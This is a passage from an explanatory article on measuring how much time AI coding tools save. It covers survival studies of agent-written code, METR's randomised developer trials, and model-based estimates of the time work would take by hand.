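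GitClear's report doesn't identify which lines AI wrote. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that GitClear could only compare the periods before and after Copilot. Harding and Kloster assumed that Copilot use rose from zero in 2021 to 30% in 2023 and found a correlation of 0.98 between that assumed use and churn, but almost anything else that grew over those years would correlate about as strongly. They also found that 71% of the lines developers replaced in 2023 were less than two weeks old, up from 65% in 2022, but that share can rise simply because developers replace less old code.

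GitClear now measures AI use directly, with usage data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (*Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*). According to its *AI Research Background*, a January 2026 report found that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn. If a non-user wrote 1,000 lines and 50 of them churned, a heavy user would have 450 churned lines and 3,800 to 9,500 durable ones, for a churn rate between 4.5% and 10.6%, compared with the non-user's 5%. GitClear adds that the productivity gap partly reflects who uses AI most. LeadDev, a news site for software managers, covered a newer GitClear analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Harding told the site that churn had risen "only somewhat".

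### Following a line through a project's history

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the concern on pull requests that contain signs of whether an agent or a person wrote them. In November 2026 they re-examined the same code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* to find out how much the answer depends on the method.

Both studies use Git, the system that stores the history of most software projects. Its "blame" command normally shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Running it in reverse from the merge shows the last commit in which each line still exists. The next commit changed or deleted the line.

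A cruder method checks the line's original position in the file. Suppose an agent adds line 40, and a colleague later inserts ten lines above it. The agent's line is now line 50, but a program that checks line 40 finds different text and records a change. If someone renames the file, the program may record every line in it as deleted. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand to compare the methods. When the program followed the line itself, 98.7% of the changes it reported were real, compared with 35.9% when it followed the line number. Following the line itself still missed about 7% of real changes.

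In most studies, a line's survival ends with the first commit that changes or deletes it, whatever the reason, so an extra space counts as much as a complete rewrite. In the lingo.dev project, for example, one commit restyled 128 lines written by the agent Devin to fix a failing automated check. Rahman and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which counts only edits that alter the structure of the surrounding function, such as adding a condition, and ignores edits such as renaming a variable. Under this definition, the lingo.dev commit counts as changing 17 lines instead of 128.

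### Survival curves and hazard ratios

When a study ends, most of the lines are usually still unchanged, and nobody knows how long they will last. Simply comparing the shares of unchanged lines favours newer code. Suppose 3% of the unchanged lines change each month, whoever wrote them. At the end of December, 72% of the human-written lines merged at the end of January would still be unchanged, compared with 94% of the agent-written lines merged at the end of October, even though both kinds of code are equally durable.

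A Kaplan–Meier curve, which the previous section used for open pull requests, avoids this problem by comparing lines of the same age. The share still unchanged at age t is

S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of unchanged lines still under observation just before age i, dᵢ is the number that change at that age, and the product runs over all ages up to t. As with the open pull requests, unchanged lines drop out of n when their observation ends. Statisticians call them *censored*.

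This section uses the hazard ratio, as the previous section did for merges, to compare how fast agent lines and human lines change. If 10 of every 10,000 human lines still unchanged are changed on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 of every 10,000 such agent lines are. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer than human code. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

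A ratio of 0.8 doesn't mean that the share of changed lines is 20% lower. If the ratio stays constant over time, the two survival curves are related by

S(agent) = S(human)^HR.

For example, if 65.5% of human lines are unchanged at some age and the ratio is 0.83, then about 70% of agent lines are unchanged at that age.

### Weighting by line or by pull request

*Will It Survive?* covers 648,959 lines of code that 2,794 pull requests added to 215 open-source projects. All the pull requests were merged before August 2025, and Rahman and colleagues followed the lines until the end of that year, at least five months after each was merged. They compared agent code only with human code in the same project, because some projects rewrite their code much more often than others.

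When every pull request had equal weight, the hazard ratio for changes to agent code relative to human code was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of the study, 28.0% of agent code and 34.5% of human code had changed. When every line had equal weight, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), and the difference was no longer significant.

Rahman and colleagues use an invented project to show why the weighting matters. People submit 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. Human code looks short-lived when counted by line, because 10,000 of the 10,990 lines (91%) have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have been changed.

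A line-weighted figure describes the code a project now contains, most of which may come from a few huge changes. Weighting each pull request equally comes closer to showing what happens to a typical draft, which is what users need to know when deciding whether to ask for one.

The difference between agent and human code appeared after the first two weeks, the period GitClear uses for churn. The hazard ratio was 1.01 during those two weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. The results from these projects don't support the idea that developers soon throw agent code away.

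The result also depends on the agent. Copilot's ratio was 0.75 and Codex's was 0.69, while Devin's code changed about as soon as human code. Cursor and Claude Code had ratios well above 1, but they supplied only 44 and 31 pull requests, too few for a reliable estimate. The agent labels are also imperfect. In a check of 325 pull requests labeled as agent work, the agent had made substantive code changes in 89%, and people had made all the substantive changes in 6%.

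### Nine choices, 88 analyses

In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues varied nine choices researchers make when measuring survival. Each row below gives one choice, the team's advice and an example of the choice's effect. The hazard ratios compare agent code with human code, and most do not differ significantly from 1.

| Choice | Advice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line | Follow the line itself, not its number | By number, 65% of sampled human lines changed; by identity, 29% |
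| Which files to include | Leave out third-party and generated files | Ratio for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together: 0.38 with them, 0.89 without |
| What to count | Report results per line and per pull request | Devin's ratio: 0.90 per line, 1.19 per pull request |
| What ends survival | Report deletions, rewrites and changes of spacing separately | Almost 19% of edits to a line's content changed only its spacing |
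| Why a line changed | Check the classifier against labels by people | Only keyword rules found that Devin's code changed for different reasons from human code |
| What to compare | Compare code within the same project | Devin's ratio: 0.90 across projects, 1.06 within them |
| How to calculate uncertainty | Treat lines from one project as related | "Changed sooner" results for Devin across projects: 15 of 22 before, 3 of 22 after |
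| How long to observe | State the period and test a longer one | Devin's ratio rises from 0.90 to 1.70 with at least eight months of observation |
| Who made the later change | State the rule for crediting agents | People's share of later commits to agent code: 88% by author, 84% if a co-author label counts |

Combining the choices that affect survival gave 88 analyses, 44 for Devin and 44 for the other four agents together. In 24 of the analyses for the four agents, their code lasted longer than human code. In 19 there was no significant difference, and in one their code changed sooner. Most of the advantage came from Copilot. Devin's code lasted longer in one analysis and changed sooner in three, with no significant difference in the other 40. That is no more difference than chance would produce.

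Devin's results vary so much partly because of a single pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines make up 42% of all the Devin lines in the study, and fewer than 5% of them changed. Removing that pull request raises Devin's line-weighted ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Requiring eight months of data also changed the ratio, because it excluded newer pull requests, including this one. When the researchers kept the same exclusions but shortened the observation period again, the ratio hardly moved.

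A single commit can change thousands of lines in one project, so those lines are not independent observations. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals for Devin about 50 times too narrow. The proper intervals are very wide. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so a comparison within projects could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

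The checklist also recommends that researchers report separate hazard ratios for different periods if the ratio changes over time, and that they publish the results of all reasonable combinations of choices instead of just one. A manager can apply the most important parts without statistics, by asking which files a vendor's retention figure includes, how it weights large changes, and whether it compares AI code with human code from the same project. Even comparisons within the same project can mislead when samples are small. In one project, 17% of 332 agent lines changed, compared with 93% of 296 human lines. In another, 73% of 30 agent lines changed, compared with 1% of 1,068 human lines.

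### Why other studies disagree

Popescu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Will It Survive?*. According to Rahman and colleagues, the Popescu study took the first commit of each pull request and checked its lines after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits kept all their lines more often than commits from any of the five agents, though the differences were small. Three weeks is too short to show the late advantage that Rahman and colleagues found. When they applied a similar design to their own data, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code did worse than people at three weeks, while Codex and Copilot did better. In comparisons within the same project, only Copilot still differed from people, and its code lasted longer.

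In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. In the raw data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines survived, but the agent lines were newer on average. Comparing lines of the same age within the same project gave a hazard ratio of 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear overall difference in survival.

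Xia and Miller then separated the changes by purpose. Agent lines received corrections, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, at a 49% higher rate than human lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Agent code was less likely to change for other reasons, such as formatting or preparing a release, so the overall rates of change were similar.

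This finding is sensitive to how researchers label commits. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their data, the hazard ratio for corrections was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither differed significantly from 1. After they adjusted for labelling errors, about 24% of the commits that changed either kind of code were corrections. Their data therefore don't confirm the higher correction rate, but they don't refute it either, since 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.49.

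*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file over 90 days and found that no agent's files had more than people's did. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a verified fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Both results can be true, since a file can receive fewer commits overall and still need more fixes.

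Studies also disagree about who maintains agent code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed it, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made 72.6% of the fixes they identified. The first figure covers every kind of change over at least five months, and the second covers only verified fixes in the first 30 days. A person's commit can also contain code that an agent wrote.

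### Why retention is not a saving

Code can last because nobody uses it. If no customer opens a report, nobody will complain about it, and its code could stay unchanged for years. Other code survives because it is so hard to understand that developers are afraid to change it. That code counts as fully retained even though it wastes time whenever someone has to work around it.

Survival also depends on where the code is. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and number of recent changes were better predictors than the code itself of whether someone would change the file again. Lines in test files lasted longer than other lines. An agent that writes many tests will therefore have higher retention than one that works on the most frequently changed part of a program, even if both write equally good code.

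Good code often changes because people want it to do more. If customers like a new search page, the team may add filters the following month and replace half the lines, but the original draft still saved its full baseline time. Some early changes continue the same job. Devin's later edits to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of these edits and found that 14 continued the original task or started the next one in a series.

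A draft can be useful even if the team deletes all of it. *Agentic Much?* suggests that agents let teams build several versions of a feature with little effort before choosing one. Suppose a team merges three experimental versions behind a switch, tests them with users and deletes two. If the versions are the same length, retention is 33%, but the experiment may have saved the team from spending weeks on the wrong design.

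### Turning corrections into minutes

Retention can't supply L, the later-rework term in the net-saving formula, but a count of corrections can, if someone also measures how long the corrections take:

**L = c₁m₁ − c₀m₀.**

Here c₁ is the average number of later corrections per AI-drafted change, and m₁ is the average human time per correction, including diagnosis, repair and review. The terms c₀ and m₀ are the same averages for comparable changes that people made without AI.

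The figures from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues give a rough estimate of L. If each affected pull request needed one fix that took 90 minutes of human time, L would be (0.0368 − 0.0234) × 90, or about 1.2 minutes per pull request. A fix would have to take almost 19 hours for L to reach the 15 minutes in the first section's example. But this estimate covers only 30 days and only fixes that arrived in a later pull request to the same file.

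Code that needs more corrections can still take less human work. Agents make 72.6% of the fixes to agent code. If a fix takes 90 minutes of human time when a person makes it and 20 when an agent does, the average for agent code is about 39 minutes per fix. If people fix all the human-written code by hand, L is −0.7 minutes, so agent code takes slightly less human time to maintain even though it needs more fixes.

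Counting corrections is better than counting corrected lines. At Xia and Miller's rates, bug fixes would alter 8 lines of a 200-line agent change within 180 days, compared with 5.4 lines of a human change of the same length. The extra 2.6 lines could come from one mistake that takes five minutes to fix or two that take a day each.

A team can estimate L from its own records in five steps:

1. Choose similar AI-drafted and hand-written changes from the same project, and follow both for the same time after merging.
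2. List the later commits that alter each change, and look separately for repairs elsewhere in the project that the change made necessary.
3. Count a repair only if the original fell short of the required standard when the team adopted it. The restyling of Devin's code in lingo.dev would count if passing the style check was part of the standard, even though the program behaved the same. New features and changed requirements would not.
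4. Record the human time for each repair, including time spent finding the cause and reviewing the fix. If one repair covers several earlier changes, divide the time among them.
5. Subtract the average for hand-written changes from the average for AI-drafted ones.

Commit messages are unreliable for the third step. A keyword rule labelled the lingo.dev commit a correction because its message began with "fix", while two of three language models labelled it an improvement. Rahman and colleagues found that language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. The models' label matched the human one 86% of the time when all three agreed, but only 54% of the time when two did, so those commits still need human review.

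Here is an invented result for 100 changes of each kind over six months:

| | AI-drafted | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits that add features | 30 | 30 |
| Later corrections | 12 | 8 |
| Human time per correction | 50 min | 45 min |
| Total correction time | 600 min | 360 min |
| Correction time per change | 6.0 min | 3.6 min |

L, the later rework per adopted change, is 2.4 minutes. The feature commits don't affect L, although they would lower the retention of both groups. If 60% of drafts are worth adopting, later rework reduces the expected net saving by 0.6 × 2.4, or about 1.4 minutes per task.

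One serious failure can take more time to fix than all the ordinary repairs combined. If a single AI-drafted change caused an outage that took people another ten hours to resolve, L would rise from 2.4 to 8.4 minutes. A team with only 100 changes may see no such failure, or may see one by bad luck, so it should report the time spent on rare failures separately and keep tracking the code.

Teams that can't trace every change can start with the ones most likely to need repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when one agent pull request had ten times as many commits as another in the same project, it had about six times the odds of needing a verified fix. Xia and Miller found that agent code changed sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. A sample chosen this way will overrepresent bad cases, so the team needs to reweight the results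 to match its normal mix of changes before using them to calculate L.

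## Comparing with the time the work would take without AI

To calculate the net time a draft saves, a team subtracts the human time the draft requires from the baseline time, B, which is how long the work would have taken without AI. Any error in B changes the calculated saving by the same number of minutes. Suppose a task takes 45 minutes with AI and would have taken 60 by hand, so the saving is 15 minutes. A team that overestimates the baseline by 25%, at 75 minutes, will report a saving of 30 minutes, double the true figure.

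Nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else:

| Source of the baseline | What the team compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Tasks or people assigned by chance to work with or without AI | Many people no longer want to work without AI |
| Matched past work | Current tasks and similar ones from before AI | Tasks, staff and projects change over time |
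| Worker estimates | Time with AI and the worker's guess at the time by hand | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Model estimates | Time with AI and a language model's guess at the time by hand | Few measured times exist to check the guesses against |

Studies differ even more in the outcomes they measure than in the baselines they use. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures in research on AI coding assistants and productivity, although a typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every context.

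### METR's 2025 randomised trial

METR's first trial measured working time on real tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. Each task went through these steps:

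1. The developer described a real task from the project, normally one that would take two hours or less.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and made any changes that a reviewer asked for.
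5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

Total working time includes instructing the AI system, reading its drafts, repairing them and starting again after a bad one. The trial therefore came close to measuring the net time saved without timing each part separately. It left out the reviewers' time and any rework after the merge.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can change how people divide up and write their code. When these developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

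The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On average, the tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. The researchers used a regression to compare tasks of similar difficulty. In simplified form, it is

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast),

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is eᵇ − 1. After this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. A task that took 100 minutes by hand would take about 119 with AI, a net saving of −19 minutes.

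The developers believed the opposite: before the tasks, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

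The developers' mistaken belief may also explain why they kept using tools that slowed them down. They didn't have to use AI on any task, so they could have worked without it if they had known its effect.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs in the code editor Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In screen recordings of tasks done with AI, reviewing and cleaning up its output took about 9% of working time, or 11 minutes of a 119-minute task. Waiting for output took another 4%. These developers lost time even though their acceptance rate, near 44%, was well above the 27% in GitHub's early Copilot data. The two rates are measured in different units.

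The time a task would take without AI depends on who does it, so a draft that saves a newcomer hours can slow down an expert. These developers knew their code very well, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they had done often. AI sometimes helped a great deal on unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes), estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

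One trial with 16 developers can't settle how AI affects programmers in general. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if their true effects varied as much as those in medical and economic trials. The results could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more, even without any progress in AI. It put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

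### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the trial's design to measure the current effect of AI.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
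|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means AI saved time. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so either result on its own is consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, mainly because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial.

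More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to this. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Developers had already held back tasks to some extent in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they hadn't submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

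Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time for eight of them by 10% and for the other two by 90%, so the ten tasks take 444 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. The regression can't correct this, because the two tasks never enter the data.

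Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of those. Suppose half the tasks take one hour by hand and half take five, and AI halves both times. The average with AI is 1.5 hours. If developers working by hand finish only the short tasks, their average is one hour, so AI appears to make the work take 50% longer. Adjusting for the forecasts would remove much of this error, since the unfinished tasks had long forecasts.

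Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they could use AI, so the tasks done with and without AI access didn't always meet the same standard. Calculating a net saving requires the finished work to meet the same standard with and without the draft, so a trial needs a blind check of that work, as a fix-up study does.

### Trials that avoid the problem

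METR has proposed several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Researchers could also assign each person to use AI for all tasks or for none, instead of assigning task by task. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and differences between people would make the result less precise.

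Another option is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8×.

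Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, and participants couldn't choose a task that suited the tool. However, the pilot only shows that Fable 5 saved 3.6 hours compared with an older model, Opus 4.6. It can't show how long the work would take by hand. If it would take 12 hours by hand, Fable 5 would save 7.6. A single task is also weak evidence about other kinds of work.

The proposal in *we need to get serious about uplift studies* is to estimate once how long each task in a fixed set takes without AI, then time people doing the tasks with each new model. It puts the cost at around $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that take an average of an hour with AI, and perhaps ten times that for experts in valuable fields. Different people would have to do the tasks each time, because anyone who had done one before would be faster. Errors in the original estimates would affect every figure for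 time saved, but would largely cancel out when comparing one model with the next.

### Matched past work

A company that kept good records before it adopted AI can compare people's current work with their past work. He and colleagues followed the same developers for 28 months, starting before most of them used AI, and used the tools' usage records to date each person's adoption. This comparison avoids mistaking existing differences in speed for an effect of AI, since faster developers may adopt it first.

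Studies without such records have to infer who used AI from clues such as settings files or co-author labels. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two coding agents, reviews studies of this kind. Their results range from no effect to a 40% rise in merged pull requests, and some large early gains faded within months. A study that misses some AI users and counts them as non-users will tend to underestimate the effect.

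Other things also change between the two periods. Suppose AI users took 60 minutes for a typical bug fix last year and take 45 now. Over the same period, colleagues who don't use AI went from 60 minutes to 55 because the company bought faster test servers. Subtracting their 5-minute improvement from the AI users' 15-minute improvement leaves a saving of 10 minutes. The method still assumes that both groups would have improved equally without AI.

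It is also hard to find past tasks that match. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed*, points out that features, bugs and other units of software work have no standard size. Counting lines of code doesn't help, since AI can make code longer without adding anything useful. A team can do better by matching tasks on the person, the project, the type of work and a time forecast made before starting. Forecasts made after the team starts using AI should still be of the time the work would take without it, so that they are comparable with the earlier ones.

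The old records also have to show working time, not just the dates when pull requests opened and merged.

### Worker estimates

Asking people costs almost nothing, and researchers rely on it heavily. The Microsoft study cites a review that found surveys of developers' satisfaction were the most common measure of productivity. The study also warns that what developers report may not match what they deliver.

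Developers in the 2025 trial judged AI's effect poorly but were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. This suggests that a team can get a better comparison by asking, before the work starts, how many minutes the task would take without AI, and then timing the work instead of asking how much faster it felt. An estimate made afterwards may be too low if the finished draft makes the problem look easy, or too high if the person counts every detail the AI added.

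Early estimates still need checking because, as Shore notes, software teams are nearly always too optimistic about how long their work will take. If the team does ten tasks by hand and they take 30% longer overall than forecast, it can multiply the other baselines by 1.3. Otherwise, it would underestimate the time AI saves.

### METR's transcript method

Language models can estimate baselines for thousands of tasks that nobody has time to assess. METR tried this on 5,305 transcripts, which are records of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Seven of its technical staff produced them in January 2026. The method has four steps:

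1. GPT-4o summarises what the agent did in each session and keeps the changes to the code.
2. GPT-5, acting as the judge, decides which parts of the work succeeded. It then estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce them without AI.
3. A program estimates each person's working time from the messages they typed.
4. Dividing the judge's total for a day by that day's working time gives a time-savings factor.

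The judge gives no credit for failed or abandoned work, for setting up the agent, or for fixing trivial mistakes that only the agent would have made. The time people spent on all this still counts in the third step. The basic net-saving formula treats discarded drafts the same way.

The third step also deals with people who run several agents at once. The program divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts a window if the person typed at least one message in it. It counts the window once, however many sessions the person was using. Here is an invented hour with two agents:

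| Window | Messages to agent A | Messages to agent B | Time counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:10 | 2 | 1 | 10 min |
| 10:10–10:20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:20–10:30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:30–10:40 | 1 | 0 | 10 min |
| 10:40–10:50 | 0 | 3 | 10 min |
| 10:50–11:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person worked for 30 minutes. Adding the two sessions' times together would give 40 minutes, because it counts the first window twice. Timing each session from start to finish could give nearly two hours. If the judge thinks the two tasks would have taken 90 and 60 minutes by hand, the factor is 150/30, or 5×.

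These windows record attention only roughly. A ten-second message counts as ten minutes, while 25 minutes of reading code without typing may not count at all. The method therefore probably misses some review time, which would make the factor too high. It also leaves out the time colleagues spend on the result.

The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. Running more agents may save time, but people may also run more of them when they have many easy, low-value tasks.

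METR checked the judge against only 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own sessions, and another person estimated the other eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones and usually higher, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. These comparisons can show that the judge's estimates are close to people's, but not that either are accurate, because nobody timed the 34 tasks being done by hand.

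### Epoch AI's analysis of the Codex repository

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The analysis covered 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided it evenly among the days on which the author had saved changes for that pull request, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

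| Quarter | Contributor-days | Estimated at 12 hours or more | Estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributor-days contained work that the models estimated would take a person at least 24 hours by hand. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure comes from only two of 101 contributor-days. The rise since late 2025 is clearer because it is based on far more days.

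The three models' time estimates ranked pull requests in almost the same order but differed in size. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates were 2.5 times too long, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would take 9.6 hours, which a person could do in a day without AI. A constant error wouldn't explain the upward trend, since it would inflate every quarter's estimates by the same factor.

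Epoch AI had no record of how long the contributors worked, so its figures can't be converted into a time-savings factor. Splitting hours evenly among days may also be wrong, because someone who works on a change all week but saves it only on Friday will seem to have done a week's work in one day.

### Why both methods give upper bounds

METR and Epoch AI both ask how long it would take to reproduce what people made with AI. But without AI, people would have made something smaller or something else.

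The judge's estimate also assumes a general experienced engineer, while the person doing the work is often a specialist who would be faster. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made that day's work, all of them gave lower figures than the judge's central estimate.

A person's whole day speeds up less than the part they do with AI. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding four times as fast with AI and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 20/8, or 2.5×. The transcripts leave out AI help with tasks other than coding. If AI sped up those tasks much more than coding, the overall gain could exceed the coding factor, so the coding factor isn't a strict upper bound.

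### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Suppose someone uses AI to build a small tool in one hour instead of ten. They save nine hours only if they would have built the tool anyway. Otherwise, the gain depends on how much they wanted it. Let V be the most time they would have spent by hand to have the tool, and let A be all the human time it takes with AI. The gain is then

**min(V, B) − A.**

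| Most time they would have spent (V) | Would they have built it by hand? | Saving a judge would report | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | Yes | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 4 hours | No | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 30 minutes | No | 9 hours | −30 minutes |

In the last case, the tool was a waste of half an hour, even though AI built it ten times as fast.

People often use AI for work they wouldn't have done without it. One METR staff member assessed eight pull requests and counted 3.5 of them as such work. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. In a survey that METR cites, Anthropic's staff put the share at 27% of their AI-assisted work. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week with an agent, the judge estimates that the same work would take 40 hours by hand, and 47% of both figures is work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The apparent saving is 30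 hours, but only about 16 of those come from work the person would have done anyway. If the extra work was worthless, subtracting the 4.7 hours spent on it leaves a gain of about 11 hours.

Economists face the same problem when a price falls and people buy more of something. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, treat the time a task takes as its price. A person with a fixed amount of time chooses the mix of tasks that produces the most value, and chooses a new mix when AI makes some tasks cheaper. In their model,

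**gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks.**

The old tasks are the ones the person would choose without AI, and the new tasks are the ones they choose with it. The gain on each set is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI.

The first section's example had a fairly narrow range, from 33% to 50%, because AI only halved the time for a pull request. METR gives another example, in which AI cuts that time from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. A person who splits a ten-hour day evenly between the two used to produce five documents and one pull request, and now produces five of each.

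| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 10 hours without AI, 6 with | 67% |
| Value, if it equals √(documents × pull requests) | √25 / √5 | 124% |
| New tasks | 30 hours without AI, 10 with | 200% |

The more AI changes the cost of a task, the less a time saving alone can tell us about value.

A team can estimate the range for one kind of task by counting how often people do it with and without AI. Suppose an analyst used to make two charts a week, at 60 minutes each. With AI, a chart takes 10 minutes and the analyst makes 12 a week. The saving is at least 2 × 50 = 100 minutes a week and at most 12 × 50 = 600. If the number of charts would rise steadily as the time per chart fell, the gain is the midpoint, 350 minutes. For something the analyst never made before, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit can be very large.

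These limits assume that people know how much time AI saves them and choose their tasks accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this, and someone who misjudges the savings can fill the day with tasks that make them less productive. In that case, the gain in value could fall below the gain on old tasks.

### Speed and value in the 2026 survey

The technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected this difference and was surprised that it wasn't larger. In its example, a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to make a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. Even with no gain on other work, the researcher is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast as before, though the website may add very little to the research.

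Questions about value are better in principle but harder to answer. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce last month's value without AI. Another asked what fraction of that value they could have produced in the month without AI. The two answers should be roughly reciprocal, so someone who would need two months should say half, but they were noticeably inconsistent.

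Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and keen AI users may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

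### Choosing a baseline

The best method depends on what records a team has and whether its members will work without AI.

| Setting | Budget | Baseline to use |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small team | Very little | Estimates of the time by hand, made before each task, with a few tasks done by hand to correct them |
| A company with working-time records from before AI | Moderate | Past work by the same people, matched on type and forecast, with slower adopters as a comparison |
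| Many agent sessions but no earlier records | Moderate | Model estimates, checked against tasks that people have timed by hand |
| People willing to do some tasks without AI | High | Random assignment of tasks listed in advance |
| People unwilling to work without AI | High | Fixed tasks, with paid outsiders working by hand or with an older model as the baseline |

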